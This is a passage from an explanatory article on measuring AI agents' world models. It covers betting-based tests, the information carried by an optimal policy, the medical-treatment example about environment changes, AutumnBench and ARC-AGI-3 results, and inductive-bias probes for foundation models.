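
of the best possible chance of success. Suppose this loss is 10%. If the better option succeeds 90% of the time, the agent picks the worse one only about 11% of the time, so its choices show that it can tell the two apart. If the better option succeeds 55% of the time, the agent could pick the worse one 55% of the time and still lose only 10%. Bets with lopsided odds therefore reveal more about what an agent knows.

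Nayebi applies the same reasoning to environments with hidden states. An experimenter prescribes a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on what it will observe. An agent that does well on average must remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions, but it need not distinguish histories that none of the bets separate. Low loss is therefore evidence only about what the bets cover, just as low prediction error is evidence only about the situations in the data.

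The experimenter also cannot use the recovered model to answer every counterfactual question. The model gives a probability of 0.9 that a press yields 1, but it does not determine whether a press would have yielded 1 on a particular occasion when the agent stayed.

### What one optimal policy reveals

Many agents pursue one reward and cannot accept other goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that the optimal policy of such an agent provides n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits.

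A policy picks one of four actions in each of ten states, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. Harwood and colleagues start from a uniform prior over all environments. For any reward that is not the same in every state, each policy is then optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but about a millionth of the environments, which amounts to 20 bits of information.

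This is a small part of what there is to know about an environment of this size, which has 360 independent transition probabilities. Twenty bits could not specify even four of them to two decimal places. An agent can act optimally for one reward and know little about what would happen if it acted differently.

None of these results applies to an agent that does the same thing whatever its environment or goal. An agent that always stays fails at every goal that requires pressing the lever. Its failure rate on those goals is 1, which makes the denominator of Richens and colleagues' bound zero and exceeds Cifuentes's limit of one half. The agent also loses all of Nayebi's bets about presses because it never presses. The information result does not help either. An optimal agent in the lever example stays if p is 0.1 and presses if p is 0.9, so its choice reveals one bit. An agent that stays in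 both cases reveals nothing, even when staying is optimal.

### When the environment changes

Even an agent that correctly predicts the effects of all its actions may not know what would happen if its environment changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on hidden differences between patients. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome.

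Now the doctors give everyone a second drug that raises blood pressure to a fixed level. In the true environment, treatment B then succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment A for 20%. Bellot and colleagues construct a model that matches the true environment for both treatments before the change, but predicts that A will succeed for 80% of patients afterward and B for 40%. An AI with this model would choose the wrong treatment, and no test in the original environment could have revealed the error.

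Both models correctly predict the result of every action available in the original environment, so by the working definition both contain full knowledge of it. Only one model still predicts every result correctly once the second drug becomes available, so a test has to change the environment to detect this difference in knowledge.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test, called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment with no reward and no time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a task in the same environment or a modified version of it. Its score depends only on what it does in the task, so the test works for people and any kind of AI model.

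AutumnBench applies this design to 43 small grid worlds, including Atari-like games and simulations of growing plants. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** the agent watches a partly hidden sequence of events and picks the correct final picture from six options.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
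- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

An agent that found, during exploration, a part of the environment where little changes could predict its observations there perfectly, but this would not help it with most of these tasks.

The experimenters recruited 517 people and gave each problem to 20 of them. They used the 80th percentile score on each problem to represent an engaged person, which gave an overall human score of 90.2%. Of the five AI models in the original comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 27.5%. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall, with 19.8% on change detection, 44.2% on masked frames and 55.8% on planning.

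The results also give some evidence about coverage. Each grid world is a program with a list of rules, so Warrier and colleagues could count how many rules an agent triggered while exploring.

| Agent | Rules triggered | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 0.02 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.5% | 0.40 |
| o3 | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 0.31 |
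| Qwen3-235B | 69.3% | 0.34 |

The AI models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was not quite statistically significant. People's scores showed no such correlation, probably because they triggered nearly all the rules in every world. The number of rules triggered explains only part of the results, since Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more rules than o3 but had a lower overall score.

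People also explored differently from the models. They used about an eighth of their distinct actions on resets and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen, while every model used less than 7% on the two combined. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone checking a hypothesis would. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that these differences caused the higher scores.

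AutumnBench measures both knowledge of an environment and the ability to apply it, so a low score does not prove ignorance. An agent given the true program for every world still scored below people on all three tasks. It used simple methods, such as a depth-limited search for planning, so it could not always use the program well.

A high planning score can also be misleading. An agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal about 40% of the time on average, and it always reached the goal in nine worlds. The agent being tested can also keep learning during the planning task, which the random-action test for the lever rules out. Before it explores, the agent already knows which type of task it will face, so it can concentrate on what that task requires.

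These scores are not a good guide to what current AI systems can do. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ARC-AGI-3, a different set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The main score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding tool and 99.2% with the Schema system, which has the model write the rules of the game as a program. The system checks the program against everything the agent has seen, uses it to search for plans, and stops a plan as soon as a prediction is wrong.

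The check against the whole history guards against a predictor that is accurate only in its current circumstances. In one game, an agent without this check revised its program and predicted the current level better, but the program then reproduced only 65.2% of the agent's full history, down from 97.7%. Accurate predictions were also not enough for good play. In another game, an agent without the planning tool entered a level with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it needed 233 actions to finish the level, while the full system needed 65.

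### Inductive-bias probes

*AutumnBench* scores an agent on tasks within an environment. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test of how a foundation model generalizes when it learns something new. Developers train foundation models on large amounts of data and then adapt them to other tasks. Such a model might predict sequences well without having learned the states of the world that produced them.

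The experimenter specifies a world model to test for, then repeatedly fits the foundation model to small artificial datasets consistent with that world model. After each fit, the experimenter checks how the fitted model generalizes to new inputs. If it has learned the states of the specified world, it should treat inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

A lift that starts on the ground floor ends on the first floor after either "up" or "up, up, down". An experimenter could assign a random colour to each floor and fit the trained model to a few examples, one of which pairs "up" with red. A model that keeps track of the floor should then also answer red for "up, up, down". A model that has learned only which buttons people tend to press next may answer differently, even if its original predictions were just as accurate.

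This probe can detect a difference that prediction error misses, because the new task depends on the state and not on what usually comes next. But the experimenter has to know which world model to look for, so a model that has learned a different but equally useful description of the world could fail. Fitting also changes the model, and a poor result may reflect a bad fit to a small dataset. The lift example tests only whether the model keeps track of floors, not whether it has learned how often the lift breaks down.
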